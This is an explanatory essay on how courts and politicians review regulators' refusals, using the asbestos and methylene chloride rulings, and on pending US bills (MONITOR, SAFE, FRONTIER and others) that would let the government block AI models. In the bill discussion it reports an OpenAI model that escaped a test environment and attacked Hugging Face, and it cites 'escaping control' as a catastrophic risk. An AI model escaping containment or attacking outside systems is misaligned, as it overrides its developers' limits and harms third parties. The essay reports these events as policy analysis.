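A developer can sue over a refusal, and in some systems a minister or president can overrule or dismiss the official who issued it. The Pebble veto has survived one court so far. A defeat in court can also deter officials from refusing anything for years, as happened after the United States tried to ban asbestos.

### What a court checks

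Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American court cancels a decision if the agency went beyond the powers in its statute. It also cancels decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence.

Suppose a regulator refuses the first section's imaginary model because of its twelve answers about a nerve agent. The developer could argue that the law covers only models above a certain size and that this one is smaller. Or it could argue that the refusal doesn't mention a chemist's report in the file, which concluded that none of the answers would help an attacker. The regulator may have had a good reply to the report, but its lawyers generally can't add one in court. Judges look at the record, meaning the evidence and comments the agency had when it decided, and consider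 only the grounds the agency gave at the time. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), an appeals judge recently suggested that the limit to the agency's original grounds may no longer apply to pure questions of what a statute means.

### The asbestos ban of 1989

In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than a hundred studies, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer. The agency estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money.

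Asbestos companies sued. At the time, the chemicals law, TSCA, required the EPA to protect the public "using the least burdensome requirements", and listed seven kinds of restriction, the most severe being a ban. In October 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the rule. It held that the agency had to start with the lightest restriction, work out its costs and benefits, and do the same for each heavier one before it could choose a ban. The EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with no new rules and one with no asbestos, and had dismissed warning labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating how many lives they would save.

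The judges also found gaps in the record. The EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives over 13 years, at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency argued that the ban would save additional lives after 2000, when its calculations stopped. The judges accepted that uncounted benefits can tip a close case, but said an agency can't leave benefits uncounted and then use them to justify any cost.

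The agency had not studied the likely substitutes either. Making PVC pipe exposes workers to another carcinogen, and a study the EPA itself had commissioned could not confirm that asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe on cars designed for asbestos ones. Finally, the EPA adopted a new way of estimating workers' exposure after its hearings ended, so its opponents had no chance to question it. The new method raised the expected benefits by more than a third.

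Much of this criticism was fair. If worse brakes kill more drivers than asbestos kills mechanics, the ban does harm. But the duty to analyse every lighter restriction made bans extremely difficult. An agency that wants to ban 20 products and must consider seven kinds of restriction for each has to prepare 140 cost-benefit analyses, and its opponents can challenge each one in court.

The court invited the EPA to redo the analysis. Rothschild (2024) reports that the agency instead stopped trying to use this power to ban chemicals, and that people saw the law as a dead letter until Congress rewrote it in 2016. The amended law drops the words "least burdensome". The EPA must first decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk, and it weighs costs and feasible alternatives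 when choosing how.

### Who can get into court

The EPA used the new law in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Industry groups said the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups said it didn't go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court dismissed all the challenges without deciding whether the ban was lawful.

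In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), industry groups lost their challenge to an asbestos ban in the Fifth Circuit because they failed to prove standing, which requires challengers to show that a decision injures them. They devoted two sentences to the issue, named no injured member, and sent evidence only after the hearing, which was too late. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. It survived because its opponents' lawyers made a mistake, so it is still unclear how strong the 2016 amendments to TSCA are.

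A developer could easily show injury if a regulator refused its plan, but people who fear a model would have trouble doing so. When a union and health groups challenged the EPA's asbestos rule, the Fifth Circuit found their general claims about increased exposure too vague, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*. Someone who says that a new chatbot slightly raises everyone's risk of dying in a pandemic would probably fare no better. Judicial review therefore guards against wrongful refusals much more than against wrongful approvals, unless the statute gives outsiders a procedural right to rely on.

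### Loper Bright and "unreasonable risk"

Under *Chevron* deference, named after a 1984 case, American courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they can draw on the agency's view, especially if it has been consistent for a long time. They must still defer to an agency's findings of fact. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the ruling that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can leave an agency some flexibility, and that Congress can expressly ask an agency to define a term.

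That may not protect a test such as "unreasonable risk". On 15 September 2026 another panel of the Fifth Circuit cancelled the EPA's ban on most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent that has killed dozens of American workers. The judges wrote that unreasonable risk is "not a factual finding but a prudential baseline set by the statute", according to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. They therefore did not defer to the EPA on how much risk is unreasonable, and held that the EPA had set the threshold too close to zero.

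They also rejected the EPA's scientific reasoning. The agency had based its limit for short exposures, 16 parts per million, on one study of twelve people, while the workplace safety regulator allows 125. It had based its limit for long exposures on one study of rats and set aside three studies of humans. Bergeson (2026) concludes in *The East Fork Decision* that the EPA can't dismiss information in its record without a robust justification. An AI regulator that refused a model because of its most alarming test result and ignored three milder results would lose in court under the same reasoning.

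The judges also required the EPA to judge each use of a chemical separately and to take account of protective equipment that workers actually wear. If courts read an AI statute the same way, a regulator might not be able to refuse all uses of a general-purpose model because of its chemistry answers, and would have to take account of filters that work. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* gives 14 December as the deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case.

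Judges who interpret a vague test themselves sometimes side with the regulator. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the EPA's decision to list two "forever chemicals" as hazardous under a law covering substances that "may present substantial danger". Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* reports that the court read "may" as requiring only possible danger, but said the risk must be "serious and real, not hypothesized". Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, calls the ruling an unqualified affirmation of that authority.

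The two cases differ partly because the statutes differ. A legislature that wants refusals to survive in court can write "may present" into the test, state how much risk is too much, or expressly authorize the regulator to define the term. If the test is only "unreasonable risk", the first court to hear a case decides what that means.

### Is refusing a model censorship?

A clear statute could still breach the First Amendment. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, and the closest precedents concern encryption software.

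In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption, and treated posting a program online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint because officials could refuse for almost any reason, had no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions. But the full appeals court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before it did.

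In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful. A trial judge in Washington had ruled for the government in 1996, in a case where officials had let Philip Karn export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

EFF, the digital rights group that backed Bernstein's case, argues that export controls on language models repeat the mistake of the encryption rules, because activists and ordinary users need these tools to communicate and would be no safer without them. The argument is most persuasive when a developer publishes a model's weights. Researchers study and modify weights much as they do source code, and a law that required an official's consent before anyone posted them would look a lot like the encryption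 rules. A refusal can also depend on the content of a model's answers, as when a regulator objects to twelve answers about a nerve agent.

The government would reply that it is regulating what a model does. Nobody reads a model's billions of numbers to learn what its author thinks, and the majority in Bernstein's case said that much software is not expressive. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, but treated the order as a limit on the program's function, which courts allow more readily. Courts can uphold even a rule aimed at content if the danger is grave enough, as the Supreme Court did in 2010 with a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups.

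No court appears to have decided whether a ban on releasing a model is a prior restraint. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The June 2026 export controls ended before any judge ruled on them. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on those controls, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked an exemption for widely disseminated software, which exists partly to protect free access to information.

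If courts did apply the law of prior restraint, the regulator's procedure would matter as much as its test. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to act within a short, fixed time, to go to court to block a film, and to carry the burden of proof. A law that required the developer to prove safety, or that treated the regulator's silence as a refusal, would fail that standard.

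A court would probably uphold a narrow safety test for a service that runs on the developer's own servers, because such a service resembles other licensed products. It would be more likely to strike down a broad test for published weights, which is a problem for regulators because nobody can reverse the release of weights.

### The committee that can exempt a project

Politicians can also set a refusal aside lawfully. In 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam to protect a small fish, Congress created a committee that can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act. It is nicknamed the "God Squad" because its exemptions can let a species go extinct. The committee has six senior federal officials and a member from each affected state, and an exemption takes five votes.

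The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes the normal process. An agency applies for an exemption after wildlife officials find that its project would jeopardise a species. The committee may grant one only if no reasonable alternative exists, the project matters regionally or nationally, its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and the applicant acted in good faith. The committee must also order measures to limit the damage.

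In January 1979 the Endangered Species Committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act, partly because the nearly finished dam would bring less benefit than it would cost to complete. The committee allowed the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming on condition that its builders protect whooping cranes downstream. Congress then exempted Tellico through a clause in a spending law.

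The committee did not grant another exemption until 1992, when it allowed 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. Environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately pressed members to vote yes. In 1993 an appeals court ruled that such private contacts were illegal and ordered an inquiry, and the new Clinton administration withdrew the exemption request.

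On 31 March 2026 the committee met for the first time since 1992 and exempted all oil and gas activity in the federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico that the wildlife agencies had reviewed. *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) calls it the broadest exemption in the law's history. The meeting and vote took 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026).

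The committee bypassed its normal process by using a provision of the Act that says it "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. No secretary had made such a finding before. *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth said environmental lawsuits threatened domestic energy supplies while the country was at war with Iran. The Act sets no procedure for this route, so it is unclear whether the committee still had to hear evidence and make its usual findings.

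The exemption could hardly have passed the normal test. In 2025, wildlife officials found that drilling could threaten the survival of Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain, but they also prescribed an alternative that included measures to stop ships from hitting the whales. A court had cancelled an earlier version of the officials' opinion, but they replaced it before production had to stop. Nobody had refused the industry anything, and the committee removed conditions that companies were already following while they drilled. Several groups have sued.

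### Ministers and presidents

In some countries the law leaves the final decision to a minister, and officials only advise. In England, planning inspectors examine major infrastructure projects and recommend an outcome. A minister then has three months to decide and publish reasons, though the government can extend the deadline. In 2020 inspectors advised against a road tunnel beside Stonehenge because of the permanent harm to the site, but Transport Secretary Grant Shapps approved it. In July 2021 the High Court cancelled his decision because he had not properly assessed the harm to each ancient monument or considered less damaging routes. The government approved the tunnel again in 2023 with fuller reasons, which the courts upheld. A new government dropped the project in 2024 because of the cost.

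A politician can also turn an approval into a refusal. In 2011 the FDA concluded that girls of any age could safely buy the Plan B morning-after pill without a prescription. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the agency, the first time a secretary had publicly done so. In 2013 a federal judge found that her decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction.

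Congress used to protect some regulators from this kind of pressure by letting the president dismiss their heads only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this protection is unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, though not those of the Federal Reserve, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

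The heads of the FDA and the EPA never had this protection, so the ruling changes little for existing safety regulators. But it probably means Congress can't make a new AI regulator independent just by calling it independent. Dismissal is harder to police than an open override like Sebelius's, because a president who dismisses an official for refusing a model doesn't have to give that reason, and the official's successor can find plausible reasons to approve it.

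### Correction or override

Regulators make mistakes, so somebody must be able to reverse their decisions. Suppose a minister reviews the refusal of the imaginary model and finds that the testers counted six of the twelve answers twice. Reversing the refusal for that reason is a correction, which other scientists can check. If the minister instead accepts all twelve answers but allows the launch because a foreign rival is about to release a similar model, that is an override. A law may reasonably allow both. If it also requires the minister to state in writing which one applies, the regulator's finding about the danger still stands after an override, and the next developer cannot cite the launch as evidence that such a model is safe.

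Appeals and exemptions should both have time limits. The challenges to the 2024 asbestos ban failed after almost 32 months. An AI developer with a good case against a refusal would have replaced its model long before then, so a court that had to rule within 60 days would correct more errors than one with no deadline. The Gulf exemption covers leases that the government issues through 2029, and such exemptions are normally permanent. If an exemption for an AI model instead lasted 90 days, the minister would have to justify renewing it in light of what had happened since.

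Outsiders cannot compare the government's reasons with the evidence unless it publishes both. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described "recurring flip-flopping". Outsiders could not tell whether officials had corrected a mistake or made a deal. The government can withhold from the public any details that would help attackers, such as the exact wording that produced the nerve agent answers, and show them to a judge.

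Even infrequent overrides can make a refusal power pointless, because officials stop using it once each refusal becomes too burdensome to defend. A court can limit that damage by cancelling only the parts of a decision that fail legal review. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit thought the ban on asbestos brakes for new cars looked reasonable, since most manufacturers had already switched to other materials, but it cancelled that part along with the rest.

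## The bills in Congress that would let the government block a model

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it had to use an export control law that Congress had written for other purposes. Three proposals in Congress would give the department a power designed for blocking AI models. As of early December, none is law, and one is still a discussion draft.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. On 2 December, Democratic representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican representative Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies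 and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which would let developers release models without prior approval but allow the Secretary to stop a dangerous one by emergency order.

Two earlier bills would have done something similar. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review developers' safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

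In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have had 90 days to set up a testing programme for models above a computing threshold. Developers would have had to take part before deploying such a model, but would not have needed any particular result. The department would have used the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted to gather evidence before setting a legal test, which was reasonable in 2025, while the new proposals try to do both at once.

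### The five questions

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three current proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table applies the first section's five questions to each. The FRONTIER column is based on the version introduced in July, and the other two are based on the paper's comparison.

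| Question | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to use a model inside the company or release it | Training above 10^26 operations brings reporting duties; an order needs a finding of danger |
| What does the test ask? | Whether the regulator approves, after private verifiers assess the model | Whether the model meets government safety standards and is not unacceptably dangerous | Whether the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
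| Who bears the burden? | Probably the developer | Probably the developer on the standards, and the Secretary on a block | The Secretary |
| What does silence mean? | No release | The standards still bind; the Secretary's block does not happen | The model stays in use |
| Who can override? | Probably the ordinary courts | Probably the ordinary courts | Federal courts in Washington, DC |

The answers marked "probably" are inferences from usual practice. A developer that needs a licence normally has to show that it qualifies, and courts can normally review a federal agency's decision unless Congress prevents it. Either bill could set different rules. Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for the regulator's decision under MONITOR, and no rule that would turn a missed deadline into an approval. Such a rule would reverse the answer in the fourth row.

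The three bills also differ on models that a company never releases. SAFE would have evaluators test a model before the company uses it internally, whereas MONITOR's licence applies to release. FRONTIER would require no review before internal use, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order halting that use or the model's development.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Trahan introduced the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It puts the most duties on the largest developers. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also write a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10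 billion in spending must hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would be in this last group.

The verifier assesses whether the developer has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This is close to the FDA's test for drugs. If the model fails, the developer receives a list of recommended fixes and must reply in writing, but this does not block the model.

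The government can block a model only if the Commerce Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the thresholds California uses. The model must do this by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

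"Imminent" is a weak requirement because the bill defines it as "present or impending" and applies it to the risk rather than to the attack. On a literal reading, the attack could be a year away as long as the risk of it exists today, so a model already on sale that could help someone black out a city would qualify now. A court might reject that reading because it would make nearly every catastrophic risk imminent, and after *Loper Bright* judges would decide the question themselves. If Congress means that the attack must be close, it should say so, because the whole power depends on this definition.

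The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. The order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer and expires after 45 days.

A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging the danger, the Secretary must apply them to the model first and attach the result. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

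Both kinds of order must describe what makes the model dangerous, what would get the order lifted, and a fix if there is one. The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that suspends only a model's coding functions, and only for unvetted customers. In June, Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic contained no evidence, and the company had to work out from conversations what it was supposed to fix.

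A developer that objects can ask for an expedited hearing inside the department, where the Secretary has to justify the order. After that it can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and can appeal to the DC Circuit. The orders last for such a short time that many would expire before an appeals court ruled. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June controls ended without a ruling for much the same reason.

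Defying an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is a crime. A company with $8 billion in annual revenue takes in about $22 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than half of its daily revenue. The criminal penalty probably matters more to the people who would decide whether to comply.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help prevent a repeat of what happened in June, but it might not be enough. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and the department could describe that as a different ground for restricting them.

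The bill also addresses part of Anthropic's defence, which was that weaker models could write the same exploit as Fable 5. It excludes information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot would not count. A developer could still argue that its own model made no material difference to the danger.

The bill's weakest point is that the Secretary "may" issue an order but is never required to. The bill sets no deadline for answering a verifier's warning. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice.

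### What the revision changed

The main change is in how the bill treats state law. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers over catastrophic risk reports, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote that it was aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under a new summary that Trahan published on 19 November, the bill would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that her office calls this a federal floor and that the text of the revised bill had not yet appeared.

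The change won over critics on one side but, for now, lost the bill's leading Republican, Obernolte, who is not formally a sponsor of the revised version. Trahan says they are still talking. The revised FRONTIER still has no binding federal safety standards, which is why Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. The 45-day and 90-day limits come from the July text and could change before a final version.

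### One model under each bill

Suppose a developer large enough for FRONTIER's top group trains a new model. In the developer's own tests, the model breaks into three of 50 simulated company networks. The developer's framework sets the danger threshold at ten, so the model passes. An outside verifier repeats the tests with better tools, and the model breaks into 20. In several cases it uses an attack that no public source describes.

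Under the July FRONTIER text, the model is probably on sale by then, because the developer only has to publish its transparency report by the day of release, and the verifier must report at least every six months, not before each launch. The next step depends on how the verifier classifies the danger.

If the verifier decides the risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on day 5, it would lapse on day 50 unless a final order replaced it, and a final order issued on day 50 would run out on day 140. By then the developer may have fixed the model, replaced it, or won in court. If the Secretary does not act on the referral, the model stays on sale. State attorneys general who have signed up would also receive the referral, but they could enforce only the bill's reporting and verification rules, which the developer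 may not have broken.

If the verifier thinks the risk is serious but not imminent, and an earlier report had found the developer's safeguards adequate, the verifier has seven days to send a new report to the government and the developer. The developer then has seven days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. The government gets the developer's answer and the verifier's opinion by about day 28. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for not sending these documents, but it has no express penalty for sending an inadequate plan on time.

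Under MONITOR, the verifier's finding would arrive while the model was still waiting for a licence. An official could refuse the licence, or approve the model without its riskiest functions if the licence can carry conditions. If nobody acted, the model would not be released, which is safe if the verifier is right. But the verifier could be wrong. For example, 15 of the 20 break-ins might have exploited a mistake in how it built the simulated networks. The developer would then have to persuade an official to look again while a rival signed up the developer's customers, and an official who was unsure would lose nothing by waiting.

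SAFE would catch the problem earliest, because government evaluators working inside the company would find it before the company's own engineers started using the model. Early detection matters particularly for hacking ability, because a model can attack outside systems from inside its developer's network, as OpenAI's did in July when it escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. If the federal standards set a limit on this ability, the developer would have to fix the model before going further. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on whether the Secretary chose to block it.

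All of that assumes the SAFE regime is running. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the regime would take 18 months to start. If the imaginary model appeared in the tenth month, there would be no resident evaluators or binding standards. Blocking it would depend on somebody warning the Secretary and the Secretary acting, roughly as it would under FRONTIER.

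The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would send a model to the National Security Agency for review before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and that the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model, so it could be released on day 61 before an overloaded agency had finished reviewing it.

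The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill counts only events outside structured testing as incidents, so a verifier's alarming result would not qualify. The Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before Lieu introduced the bill, might not have qualified either because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it began inside a test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

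### Objections from industry

Technology companies objected to the auditing first, then to the emergency orders. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that the June draft from which FRONTIER grew could put trade secrets and private records at risk (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The July text addresses much of this concern. It lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and impose reasonable security rules on verifiers, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. The remaining worry, that more people will have access to sensitive systems, is fair because any of them could leak information or be hacked.

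The July text also protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but a verifier with two or three very large clients would then risk only its licence by being too lenient with them. That risk is real, because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem.

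*The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, from FAI, a think tank that favours the July design, argues that Congress should not write detailed technical standards into law. It says that licensed verifiers can update their methods as models change, and that the Commerce Department needs to step in only when a catastrophe is near. This is a good argument against fixed standards in a statute, but a weaker one against SAFE, where officials would set the standards and could presumably revise them without going back to Congress.

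Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers in the autumn. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, and that no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law firm notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread loss of life.

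A judge would be a safeguard against an official with a grudge, and Anthropic has more reason than most to want one. It would also help a law survive a free speech challenge, since the Supreme Court's rules for film censors require the government to be the one that goes to court. But the draft would take away powers that officials have now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He is right about the law if the June export controls were lawful, which no court has decided.

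On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests and place evaluators inside companies. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Some of this resembles SAFE. The outline may not contradict the October draft, since the government could still have to go through a judge. But it suggests that at least one large developer would now accept a test before launch.

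### Objections from safety groups

Many safety advocates liked the substance of the original FRONTIER package but objected to its effect on the states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. Trahan's revision addresses much of that complaint. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

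The delay in SAFE is harder to excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI released seven frontier models between April and November 2026. At that pace, they would release about 16 more in the 18 months before SAFE's main rules took effect. A regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, and courts tend to strike down rules written in a hurry. But the sponsors could start sooner with the parts that need the least preparation, such as giving evaluators access to models, and leave the standards for later.

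FRONTIER has a similar wait that has drawn less attention. The July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers, and gives the largest developers a year from the first licence to hire one. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the wait is also about 18 months. Emergency orders could start sooner, but the Secretary would have no licensed verifier to warn of dangers during the wait. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes the more basic complaint stated in its title.

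Staffing is probably the larger problem for SAFE. Of the proposals, it would do the most about a dangerous model, but it also depends the most on the government's ability to hire. CAISI, the government's testing body, has 20 to 30 full-time employees. Placing four resident evaluators at each of five companies would take 20 people, leaving at most ten to write the standards and do everything else.

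SAFE also goes further than the other two bills by letting CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to outsiders. A developer could therefore face a claim after a breach like the one at Hugging Face even if no official had thought the model dangerous enough to block.

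Some lawmakers think no kind of review is enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI, responded to Amodei's outline by saying Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Schiff makes a more modest case for his own bill. He told a conference in October that competition creates a "collective action problem", in which a company that takes more care than its rivals falls behind (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). Requiring everyone to have a licence would remove that disadvantage among American companies, but not against Chinese ones.

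### Prospects in the next Congress

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and said the parts of his AI package could be combined into a single bill for a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November he still hoped to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress began (Vedomosti 2026, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*). He has reason to hurry because the Democrats who take over in January have turned against overriding stricter state laws. Lieu, the next chair of the House Democratic caucus, has said he would reject any bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards.

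The Senate negotiated separately in the autumn. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. That looks like the obvious bargain, with Republicans and the industry getting one national rule in return for accepting a real power to refuse models. The election made this deal less likely, since Democrats now have less need to give up the state laws.

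From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every Democrat voted yes. SAFE currently has one Republican sponsor.

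Trump has favoured voluntary commitments and what he calls self-policing, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might slow the industry. But 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm sees openings for both parties to agree on some AI rules, though it thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

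The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Schiff, Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, Lieu would put it in Homeland Security, and Gottheimer would give the testing to the NSA. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take AI away from their committees. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, thinks disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them. He does not include a power to refuse a model among the measures that could move quickly.

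A president who would not sign a licensing law might still accept a narrower one. Hashim and colleagues remark that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does when it decides which models may be released and to whom. But companies could enforce MONITOR in court, and FRONTIER's July text would remove the informal route altogether for catastrophic risks. Officials who have been able to hold back a model by letter or request may not want to give up that power. If Congress persuaded Trump to sign SAFE by July 2027, its main provisions would take effect in January 2029, the month he leaves office.
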